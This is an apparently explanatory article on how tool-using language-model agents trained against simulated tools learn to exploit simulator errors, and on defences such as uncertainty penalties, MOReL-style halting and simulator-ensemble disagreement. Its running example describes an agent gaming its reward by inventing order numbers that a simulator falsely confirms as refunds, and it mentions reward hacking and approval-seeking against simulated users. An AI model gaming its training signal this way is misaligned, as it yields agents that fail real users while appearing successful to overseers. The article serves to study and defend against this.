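# Uncertainty penalties, simulator ensembles, cached responses and real tool calls as defences against simulator exploitation

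## How training against simulated tools rewards simulator errors

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and a program runs the tool and adds its response to the text the model reads. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks many times and training makes the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Real tools can be slow, expensive or risky to call that often, so developers frequently use a second language model to simulate their responses. This simulator makes mistakes, and when a mistake raises the agent's score, the agent can learn behaviour that scores well in training but fails with the real tools. This problem is called simulator exploitation, or model exploitation in the wider reinforcement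 learning literature.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its tool calls and responses. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the steps of a rollout in *CM2*, a method for training agents on long dialogues. The policy reads the history, writes out some reasoning, and then either calls a tool or replies to the user. After a call, the tool's response is added to the history and the policy acts again. A grader then scores the finished rollout. The grader may be a program that inspects the final state of a database or another language model that reads the transcript. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

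The update then needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits to Shao and colleagues, takes it from the policy's other attempts at the same task. The policy makes *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and attempt *i* receives the group-relative advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

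Training raises the probability of what the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Tool responses enter the formula only through the reward, so a success that rests on a false response counts as much as one that rests on correct responses. Only reward differences within the group matter, because the numerator of every advantage is zero when all attempts score the same.

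### What a tool simulator receives and returns

Researchers usually simulate tools to avoid the engineering work of implementing and maintaining real ones. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train with more than 5,000 tools. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for planning long chains of tool calls, adds that simulated calls have no side effects and do not depend on outside services being up. Its simulator is a language model prompted with the task, the user's request, the recent calls, the tool's name and description, and the arguments of the current call. It returns a short text in the style of a real tool, such as a status line or a snippet of JSON (a common format for structured data).

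Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, also include in the prompt the expected response format and one reference trajectory, a recorded example of a completed task. The simulator has no access to the real system or its data. In their example, an airline agent requests a customer's details, a call that doesn't appear in the reference trajectory. The simulator's written reasoning ends with a plan to fill the gaps with plausible data, and it returns a New York address and a date of birth for a customer who isn't in any database. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the simulator is OpenAI's o4-mini, which also judges at the end whether the agent succeeded.

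The more general term is text world model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a text describing the next state. That text may be the whole next observation or only what the action changed, as in the web-agent method DynaWeb.

### A refund that nobody owes

Suppose a shop trains a support agent with two tools. One takes a customer's e-mail address and lists her orders. The other takes an order number and issues a refund. The real refund tool refuses if the order number does not exist, if the order belongs to somebody else or if its return date has passed. The simulated version has no order database and uses only the conversation so far. If the order number appears in an earlier list of orders, the simulator approves or refuses the refund based on the return date given there. It confirms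 a refund for any other number that looks like an order number. The grader gives 1 if the rollout ends with a confirmed refund.

A customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the policy makes eight attempts at the task. In five it looks up the order. Three of those succeed, and in the other two it picks an order that is past its return date, so the simulated tool rejects the refund. In the remaining three attempts it makes up an order number, and the simulator accepts all three. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for guessing and −0.35 for looking up. The update therefore makes the correct procedure less likely, even though the simulator handled every call in those five rollouts faithfully. With real tools the three guesses would have failed,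 and the averages would have been −0.77 for guessing and +0.46 for looking up.

Simulator exploitation is learned behaviour that earns reward in the simulator because of the simulator's errors and would not earn that reward with real tools. Both conditions help distinguish it from three other problems.

An ordinary simulator error does not necessarily reward any particular behaviour. The invented date of birth above is wrong, but if no task depends on it, no behaviour scores better because of it. Similarly, an error that occurs equally often in every rollout, whatever the policy does, favours no behaviour, because its effect cancels when the formula subtracts the group's mean.

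A wrong grader produces reward hacking, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes as exploiting a misspecified objective to score highly against the designer's intent. In principle, grader errors are easy to distinguish from simulator errors by keeping the grader and swapping in the real tools. In the refund case, the reward disappears after the swap, so the simulator was at fault. If the grader had rewarded any final message containing the word "refunded", the reward would have remained. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction within a scheme of four places where simulation and reality may differ: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In practice, the two errors can be hard to separate when one model both writes the responses and awards the reward, as in the o4-mini runs, because a single mistake about what happened may corrupt both.

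A policy that has memorised the answers to its training tasks does badly on new ones, even if the tools never change. The refund trick, by contrast, carries over to every new customer in the same simulator, so testing on held-out tasks there will not reveal it.

### The transfer gap, and why training widens it

Write J_sim(π) for the average reward of a policy π with simulated tools and J_real(π) for its average reward with real ones. The transfer gap is

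$$g(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi)$$

Suppose the support agent guesses with probability *p* and otherwise looks the order up, with the 60% success rate from above. Then J_sim is 0.6(1 − *p*) + *p*, J_real is 0.6(1 − *p*), and the gap between them is *p*. Training on J_sim pushes *p* towards 1, where the agent always succeeds in simulation but never in reality.

This is no quirk of the example. Let π_s be the policy with the highest J_sim and π_r the one with the highest J_real. By definition J_sim(π_s) ≥ J_sim(π_r). Replace each J_sim by J_real + g, rearrange, and the result is

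$$g(\pi_s) - g(\pi_r) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi_r) - J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi_s) \;\ge\; 0$$

If the policy that scores best in simulation performs worse in reality than another policy, its gap must be larger by at least the same amount. In the shop example, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the loss is 0.6. The inequality also implies that the damage comes from variation in g between policies, which training acts on, rather than from the size of g. If g were the same for all policies, however large, the best policy in simulation would also be the best in reality.

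Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies that the simulator overrates, even if its errors have mean zero. Suppose ten policies all succeed half the time in reality, and a simulator independently overrates or underrates each by 10 points with equal probability. The top scorer will almost certainly be one that the simulator overrates, since the chance that it underrates all ten is 1 in 1,024. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the corresponding result for robots that learn in simulators with imperfectly known physics. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected value of a maximum is never below the maximum of the expected values.

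*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a good enough simulator could avoid the problem. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy π ranks strictly above another policy π′ in the simulator but strictly below it in the real environment. The main theorem applies when the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. Any simulator that does not order all the available policies exactly as the real environment does then reverses at least one pair, unless the simulator or the real environment scores them all equally. The reward function is the same in both, but a policy's average reward is J_sim in the simulator and J_real in the real environment. Unless J_sim and J_real rise most steeply in the same direction everywhere, some small change to the policy improves the simulated score and worsens the real one. Considering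 only nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. Still, the theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, and it establishes only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be tiny, and training may never come near it, because an algorithm that reinforces its own samples cannot reward a behaviour such as guessing until it occurs in a rollout.

The possible size of a reversal depends on the length of the task. For environments that give a reward at every step, the same paper derives a bound that grows with the square of the planning horizon, so a horizon ten times as long allows a reversal a hundred times as large. The growth is slower when there is only a single reward at the end. If each simulated response has at most a 5% chance of differing from the real tool's, a rollout of ten calls matches the real tool throughout with probability at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and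 up to 40% of rollouts may diverge. The 5% limit has to hold for every call the policy might make, including unusual ones. An average over typical calls is not enough, because training changes which calls are typical.

In robotics, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings of a walking robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. In simulators built on a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes outside the simulator. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a comparison policy. Tool simulators differ from robot simulators, but their training data is also limited, mostly to calls that somebody had a reason to make.

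### How often language models get a tool wrong

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured the "environment simulation ability" of language models. The model under test sees the environment's state before a tool call, the call and the tool's program code, and must write the tool's response and list every change to the state. To get correct answers, the researchers ran an agent in 191 environments whose tools are working Python programs, recorded what each call did, and selected 400 calls from 167 environments.

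Two scores follow. Feedback match is the share of responses identical to the real one. Config match is the share of cases in which the predicted changes lead to exactly the right state. On the 100 calls that change nothing, all seven models tested, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had a config match of 99 or 100%. On the 300 calls that do change something, it fell to between 10% and 23%. The drop depends on how many entries have to change at once:

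| Changes to the state | Config match, 400 calls | Config match, second set of 1,300 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |

Each range runs from the worst to the best of the seven models. Liu and colleagues call this drop the state-change cliff, though the decline is uneven and scores partly recover at seven changes. The calls that models still get right at seven changes are mostly repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Switching on the models' reasoning mode barely helped, with config match on state-changing calls at 19 to 25%. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the purpose on 6,230 examples scored 45.3% over the whole benchmark, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but its scores also dropped sharply at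 five changes.

The wrong updates often don't show in the response. For four of the models, at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes came with an exactly correct response, so an agent in training would see the right message even though the underlying state was wrong.

These figures partly understate simulator accuracy because exact matching counts trivial errors as failures. In one call that verifies a one-time password, Qwen3.5 identified all five entries to change but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Values like this one, which exist only at run time, occur in roughly a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. But the benchmark also makes the task easier by providing the full state and the code, whereas the simulators described earlier work from tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Models trained on an environment's own transitions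 can be much more accurate. The survey by Li and colleagues cites single-step accuracy of about 99% for such models in structured text environments like ALFWorld, a household described in text.

### Which errors pay

EnvSimBench does not sort errors by whether an agent could exploit them. An error is exploitable only if the policy can trigger it through its own calls and doing so raises the reward.

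False confirmations meet both conditions most directly. In the benchmark's one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Workout scheduled successfully" to a call that the real tool had rejected, which is the same kind of error as the refund example. This is weak evidence that false confirmations are rare, because the sample includes only 20 failing calls, all made by an agent with no incentive to look for simulator errors. A policy under training needs to find only one call that reliably produces a false confirmation to exploit the simulator.

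Training can also reward missing state updates, if the missing entry would have blocked a later step. For the one-time password, GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, so the code was not marked as used. A simulator that carried this state forward could accept the same code twice. Similar omissions might leave a voucher valid after use or a sold seat available. Among failures with three or more changes, models left out newly created records in 68 to 79% of the cases that required one.

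A policy can also exploit a simulator that does work nobody requested. Asked to analyse Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported on two companies and wrote a complete analysis of Sony into the state. If a task required both analyses, a policy could get credit for a call it never made. Simulated users create a similar problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that they tend to agree with the agent's mistakes, so a policy can learn to seek approval instead of completing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found a similar pattern, with training reward rising while competence fell.

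Simulators also make the opposite error, rejecting valid calls. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations on invented grounds, and one of them rejected entries more than eleven days apart as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other. A policy gains nothing by provoking false rejections, but they teach it to avoid a call that works. They also lower J_sim, so a measured transfer gap near zero may conceal exploitation on some tasks that false rejections offset on others.

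### Five defences

An uncertainty penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the simulator's estimated unreliability. Developers can estimate this by measuring how much several simulators' responses to the same call differ. Varying the simulator during training makes a trick that works on one version less likely to keep earning reward. Cache anchoring replays the real tool's recorded responses, or generates new ones from the nearest recorded ones, so that calls the real tool refused are also refused in training. Real-call mixing uses the real tool for some calls, rollouts or training phases, or adds recorded real trajectories to the training data. Simulator repair corrects the errors themselves, either through hardening, where developers search for inputs that produce wrong responses and fix the simulator on them, or through co-training, where they keep updating the simulator on the situations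 the policy now reaches.

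## The uncertainty penalty and its guarantee

The aim of an uncertainty penalty is that exploiting a simulator error costs the policy at least as much reward as it gains. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out this idea for offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns entirely from recordings of earlier behaviour. Their method fits a simulator to the recordings and trains the policy in it on the penalised reward

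$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the ordinary reward and *u* an estimate of the simulator's error at that step. For a language-model agent, *s* is the history so far and *a* is the tool call. The weight λ sets how much reward to subtract for each unit of estimated error. Yu and colleagues prove that if *u* and λ meet certain conditions, a policy's penalised score in the simulator is never higher than its ordinary score in reality.

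### How single errors add up to the transfer gap

The proof first splits the transfer gap into the errors of single steps. Let W_j be the policy's average reward when the simulator answers the first *j* calls of a rollout and the real tools answer the rest. W_j equals J_real when *j* is zero and J_sim when *j* covers the whole rollout. The gap is therefore the sum of the changes from each W_j to the next, and each change comes from switching a single response from real to simulated.

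How much that switch matters depends on what the policy can still earn afterwards. Let V(*s*) be the average reward the policy would go on to earn with real tools from history *s*, and let *s*′ be the history once the response has arrived. The one-step error is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathrm{sim}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathrm{real}}[V(s')]$$

and the gap is its average total over simulated rollouts:

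$$J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}\Big[\sum_t G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Yu and colleagues also discount later rewards by a factor of γ per step. These formulas omit γ because tool rollouts have a limited length.

In the refund example, G is 1 for a call with an invented order number, because the false confirmation leads to a reward of 1 and the real refusal leads to a reward of 0. G is 0 for all other calls, so the gap is *p*, as found earlier.

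### From one-step errors to a lower bound

Nobody can compute G during training, because it depends on V, the reward with real tools. Yu and colleagues replace G with a quantity that depends only on the responses. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, V lies between 0 and 1, and the size of G cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses. For a tool that always answers the same history in the same way, it is the probability that the simulator's response is wrong.

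When there are rewards at every step, V can be larger, so the distance must be multiplied by a factor *c*. Yu and colleagues set *c* to the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times that reward when γ is 0.99. They also give a version for values that change smoothly with the state, but concede that this smoothness generally can't be verified. The smoothness assumption fits tools badly, since changing one word can turn an approval into a refusal.

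The main assumption is that *u* is at least as large as this distance for every history and every call. Setting λ to *c* (or γ*c* with discounting) then makes each penalty at least as large as the one-step error, and it follows that for every policy

$$J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{pen}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}\Big[\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

An exploit that earns nothing in reality thus has a penalised score of zero or less, however well it does in the simulator.

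A lower bound is of little use if it lies far below the truth for good policies too. The main theorem (Theorem 4.4) therefore compares the policy with the highest penalised score, π̂, with every alternative. Let ε(π) be the average total of *u* over the simulated rollouts of a policy π. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

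The proof starts from the fact that π̂ earns at least its penalised score in reality. Because π̂ has the highest penalised score, that score is at least π's, which is J_sim(π) − λε(π). J_sim(π) is at most λε(π) below J_real(π), so π̂ earns at least J_real(π) − 2λε(π) in reality. The factor of 2 appears because the penalty subtracts λε(π) from π's score, and J_sim(π) can already be that far below J_real(π).

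Suppose λ is 1, and one policy succeeds in 70% of real attempts with an ε of 0.05. The learned policy must then succeed in at least 60%. A policy with 90% real success but an ε of 0.3 would by itself guarantee only 30%. The theorem therefore guarantees a result close to that of the best policy that stays where *u* is small. Yu and colleagues expect this to include whatever policy produced the recordings, since the simulator was trained on that policy's actions and should be accurate on them. A simulator that is just a prompted language model has not been trained on such recordings, so nothing ensures that *u* is small for any useful policy.

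The guarantee also weakens with every call. If *u* is 0.05 per call, a ten-call rollout has ε = 0.5. With λ = 1, the subtracted term 2λε is then 1, which is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1.

### What happens when a premise is false

If *u* is too small for some call, the policy can gain more from the simulator's error there than it loses to the penalty. This can happen even if *u* is accurate on average, because the optimizer's curse applies to *u* as well. If *u* is too large, the lower bound still holds, but good policies have a high ε, so the theorem guarantees little.

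The proof also assumes that the simulator and reality share one known reward function, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. This assumption fails when one model both simulates the tools and judges success. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that *u* has to cover errors in both. If the same faulty grader scores simulated and real rollouts, the inequalities still hold, but for the wrong objective, and the penalty does nothing to prevent reward hacking.

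Finally, π̂ is the best policy on the penalised reward, and real training may stop short of it. If its penalised score falls 0.1 below the maximum, the guarantee in the theorem drops by 0.1 too, while the lower bound remains intact. Group-relative training departs further from the theorem because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, the penalised rewards differ only by λ*u*, and λ cancels from the advantage:

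$$A_i = -\frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u)}{\mathrm{std}(u)}$$

Even a tiny λ then pushes the policy at full strength towards the attempts with the lowest *u*, although the differences may be noise.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose an honest path has a simulated reward of 0.7 and a *u* of 0.1, while an exploit has a simulated reward of 1.0, a real reward of 0 and a *u* of 0.5. The honest path scores higher if 0.7 − 0.1λ > 1.0 − 0.5λ, which means λ must exceed 0.75. If *u* is estimated from several simulators that share the error, their false responses match, and *u* for the exploit might be only 0.05. The exploit then leads by 0.3 + 0.05λ, so raising λ widens the lead. The table adds an unusual but honest path with a real reward of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.4, and the option of making no call.

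| Path | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, *u* = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Honest but unusual, *u* = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Exploit, *u* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| Exploit with shared error, *u* = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No call, *u* = 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a λ of 1, the honest path already scores higher than the detected exploit, although the exploit's penalised score of 0.5 is still well above its real reward. The penalised score becomes a lower bound on real reward only at a λ of 2. A penalty can therefore work in practice without meeting the proof's conditions, as long as *u* is sufficiently higher for exploits than for honest behaviour.

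Every λ that defeats the exploit also rules out the best honest solution, the unusual path, because that path scores below the ordinary honest path once λ exceeds two thirds. When λ exceeds 7, even the ordinary path scores worse than doing nothing.

### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, is a stricter version. Its detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair counts as known only if the detector can guarantee that the simulator's total variation distance from reality for that pair is at most α. Any unknown action sends the rollout to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where each step brings a reward of −κ. Known actions keep their ordinary reward.

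In the example, a threshold of 0.3 stops the detected exploit and the unusual honest path, and it lets the ordinary path and the shared-error exploit through without a penalty. A threshold removes the need to decide how much reward to subtract per unit of uncertainty, but the threshold itself needs tuning. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. A soft penalty also accounts for errors that build up. Ten calls with a *u* of 0.2 each incur a total penalty of 2λ under the soft penalty and none under the threshold.

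For this reason MOReL's score is only approximately a lower bound. Apart from a term for the starting state, it can exceed the real return by up to 2γα/(1 − γ)² times the largest single reward. With α at 1% and γ at 0.99, that is 198 times the reward, almost as wide as the full range of possible returns, which runs from −100 to +100 times the reward. The loss compared with the best policy also depends on how soon that policy would take an unknown action, and discounting makes the loss small if it does so only late in the task.

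Variants differ in how they treat the end state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with zero reward from then on, instead of a large negative reward. For a task graded 0 or 1 at the end, this is the same as a failure. But if each call earns a small negative reward, a policy that is unlikely to succeed could gain by triggering the stop early.

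On D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Most of this difference may be due to tuning rather than to the hard version of the penalty. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the soft penalty and searched separately for each dataset over λ, the type of uncertainty estimate, the number of networks and the length of the simulated rollouts. The average rose from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO to 65.2. They also note that MOReL's figures come from a later release of D4RL with better recordings.

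### Tests in learned robot simulators

Yu and colleagues tested what the penalty contributes by removing it. Two of their tasks reuse recordings of robots running forward but reward something new, jumping in one case and running at an angle of 30 degrees in the other, so the policy has to go beyond the recorded behaviour. A physics engine plays the part of reality. The figures are average returns over six training runs:

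| Task | Penalty from predicted noise | Penalty from disagreement | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same goal as in the recordings | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| Walker2d, same goal as in the recordings | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference on the first task but determined the outcome on the last two. Without it, returns for jumping varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. Tool agents in reinforcement learning are probably closer to the last two tasks, because training is meant to find behaviour that nobody recorded.

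Kidambi and colleagues tracked policies during training. Without safeguards, performance in the true environment often collapsed after a few hundred updates, as we would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the model. With MOReL, true performance rose almost steadily, and the pessimistic score never went far above it.

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses the soft penalty to train a walking robot. Its training method, MOPO-PPO, combines the penalty with a simulator called RWM-O. In the simulator, five output networks share one recurrent network, and each predicts the robot's next observation. The variance of the five predictions serves as *u*. When the simulator ran on its own predictions, this variance rose along with the simulator's actual error.

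Their sweep over λ has the same pattern as the table above. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the simulator, but outside it the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. A λ of 1.0 produced a working gait. On three simulated robots, the penalised method did better than the same training without a penalty, most clearly in walking tasks. In tasks where an arm moved objects, good coverage in the recordings reduced the need for the penalty.

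Li and colleagues also trained a policy for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from about one hour of recordings of the real robot (180,000 steps), and then ran the policy on it. Like the recordings in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, these contain no falls, and the penalty discourages the policy from leaving the narrow range they cover. The researchers acknowledge that the policy cannot explore beyond its data and that λ may need adjusting for each task.

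In September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tested a penalty in a setting closer to language-model agents. Their policy is a robot controller built on a vision-language model, they train it with group-relative advantages, and the simulator is a large generative model that produces eight video frames for each short sequence of actions. The estimate of error doesn't come from an ensemble. A separate network learns to predict a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, using examples where the researchers compared generated frames with what the camera really recorded. The modified reward is

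$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where α is a weight, unrelated to MOReL's. Multiplying has different effects from subtracting. A failure with a reward of 0 stays at 0, and as long as α is below 1, a success is always worth more than a failure, so the policy has no reason to stop acting. But an error in an unrewarded step that sets up a later false success costs nothing, and MOPO's guarantee does not apply. In the worked example, with *u* as H, the honest path wins only if α is above about 0.70, and again no α defeats the shared error.

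On three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, the average success rate was 63.7% with the score, compared with 60.9% for the same pipeline without it and 48.7% before reinforcement learning. After 200 training steps, success with the score was 8.0 points higher on the Spatial tasks and 2.6 higher on Object, but 2.4 lower on Goal. Those results use an α of 0.3. Raising α to 1 increased success on Goal from 61.6% to 66.2%, above the 64.0% without the score, so here too the best weight depends on the task. On a physical G1 robot, the penalised policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR, the earlier method on which it builds, and 27 for the starting policy. The difference of three successes between the penalised policy and WoVR is too small to tell the two methods apart, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

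### How good the estimates of error are

The proof holds only if *u* never understates the error, and no practical method ensures that. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict the next state and the noise around it, and take the largest predicted noise as *u*. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", so they treat λ as a setting to tune. Lu and colleagues describe this as a breakdown between theory and practice.

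Uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the simulator has learned, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the real system. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates errors that an agent could exploit. Predicted noise can serve as a measure of it in the deterministic robot benchmarks. But a search engine's results change from day to day, so a penalty based on predicted noise would penalise even a simulator that reproduced this variation perfectly.

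Lu and colleagues measured how closely six uncertainty estimates follow the true error when a policy is exploiting the simulator. They trained policies without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the true physics engine. The best estimate overall was the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines disagreement and predicted noise. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.61 for HalfCheetah, where 1 would mean that it ranks all steps exactly by their error. The HalfCheetah correlation was 0.82 on recordings from other policies that did not exploit the simulator, so the estimate was less reliable on the steps where a penalty matters most. Two estimates based on the networks' predicted probabilities had almost no correlation with the true error for HalfCheetah, at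 0.04 and −0.02.

Chen and colleagues' detector did better, but on an easier test. People labelled 50 generated video segments, 18 of them as hallucinated. The detector gave the hallucinated segment the higher score in about 94% of comparisons between a hallucinated and a sound segment. A measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, worse than chance, so good image quality did not indicate accuracy. But a test on a fixed set of segments cannot show whether the detector still works after a policy has trained against its scores.

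One answer to these criticisms is to improve the estimate. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report better D4RL results from MOPO with a single well-calibrated model than with an ensemble. Their model predicts the next state one part at a time, conditioning each part on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes a response token by token. Measuring *u* for text raises a further problem, because differently worded responses can mean the same thing.

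Another answer is to tune λ until the policy works, which helped a great deal in experiments by Lu and colleagues. But tuning requires some way to tell which policy works. Benechehab and colleagues point out that current offline methods still receive a budget of evaluations in the real environment. For a tool agent, choosing λ therefore takes real calls, even if training uses none.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues against penalties at single steps because inaccurate estimates often reduce performance and generalisation. It instead treats the simulator itself as uncertain and builds that uncertainty into the objective for the whole rollout.

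### Too much caution

Even a correct *u* can keep a policy too close to the recorded data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy with a heavy penalty always plays that machine. A policy trained without a penalty, on the whole range of payout rates the second machine might have, learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

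This alternative depends on the agent being able to experiment after training. A support agent that attempts a doubtful refund and is refused loses only one call, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account may not get a second attempt. A penalty also protects against the worst case, while the slot-machine policy does well on average across the cases it allows for.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, every method that learns only from recordings falls short of the best policy, by an amount that grows with how often that policy goes outside the recorded actions. In their experiments on Hopper, MOReL reached a return of 3,642 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only 2,354 with the same amount of data from random actions.

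Penalties need not confine a policy to its data, though. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the ensemble's standard deviation was better at detecting steps where the simulator was wrong than steps far from the recordings. The area under the detection curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for the 10% of steps with the largest simulator error and 0.79 for the 10% farthest from the recordings. A policy can therefore move far from the recordings with little penalty if the simulator is accurate there and the networks agree. In the running task of Yu and colleagues, this was enough for the robot to learn to run at angles of 30 and 45 degrees from recordings of forward running, but it failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

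## Measuring disagreement between language-model simulators

The simulators in the robot experiments predict numbers, so the disagreement between them is a variance. Tool simulators write text or JSON, so developers first have to decide which differences count. In the natural arrangement, one simulator's response enters the rollout, while two or more others answer the same call from the same history only for comparison. The estimate *u* for that call depends on how far the responses differ.

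### Four kinds of score

The simplest score compares whether each simulator reported success or an error. A finer one compares the responses field by field, which suits tools whose responses have a fixed format. For free text, a judge model can sort the responses into groups with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero when all responses fall into one group. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, count this entropy method among the mature methods for single answers.

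Token entropy needs only one simulator. It measures how widely the simulator spreads its probabilities for the next token, averaged over the tokens of a response. However, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities.

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared several such scores on question answering. Five copies of one model, each with a different role prompt, answered 2,750 questions, and the paper measured how well each score predicted whether the majority answer was right. The area under the detection curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.770 for counting votes, 0.769 for vote entropy, and 0.773 for a classifier based on distances between embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent each copy's reasoning. A classifier that used a language model's analysis of the arguments reached 0.802, but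 it needed one extra model call for every question on which the copies disagreed. Counting outcomes is therefore a reasonable start, though the test used short-answer questions rather than tool responses. When all five copies agreed, vote counting gave every question the same score, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### One call through three simulators

Suppose the support agent requests a refund for an order number it has made up, and three simulators respond:

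| Simulator | Status | Amount | Paid to | Refund ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | £39.99 | original card | R-4410 |
| B | success | £45.00 | original card | RF-982 |
| C | error, order not found | none | none | none |

A and B have the same outcome, while C differs from both. Two of the three pairs disagree, so the outcome score is 2/3. For the field-by-field score, it makes sense to ignore the refund ID, because the real tool would generate a new one each time. A and B differ in one of the three remaining fields, and C differs from each of them in all three, so the average over the pairs is (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.78. If the judge is told that amounts matter, there are three groups and the entropy score is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three responses. Otherwise there are two groups and the score is 0.92 bits.

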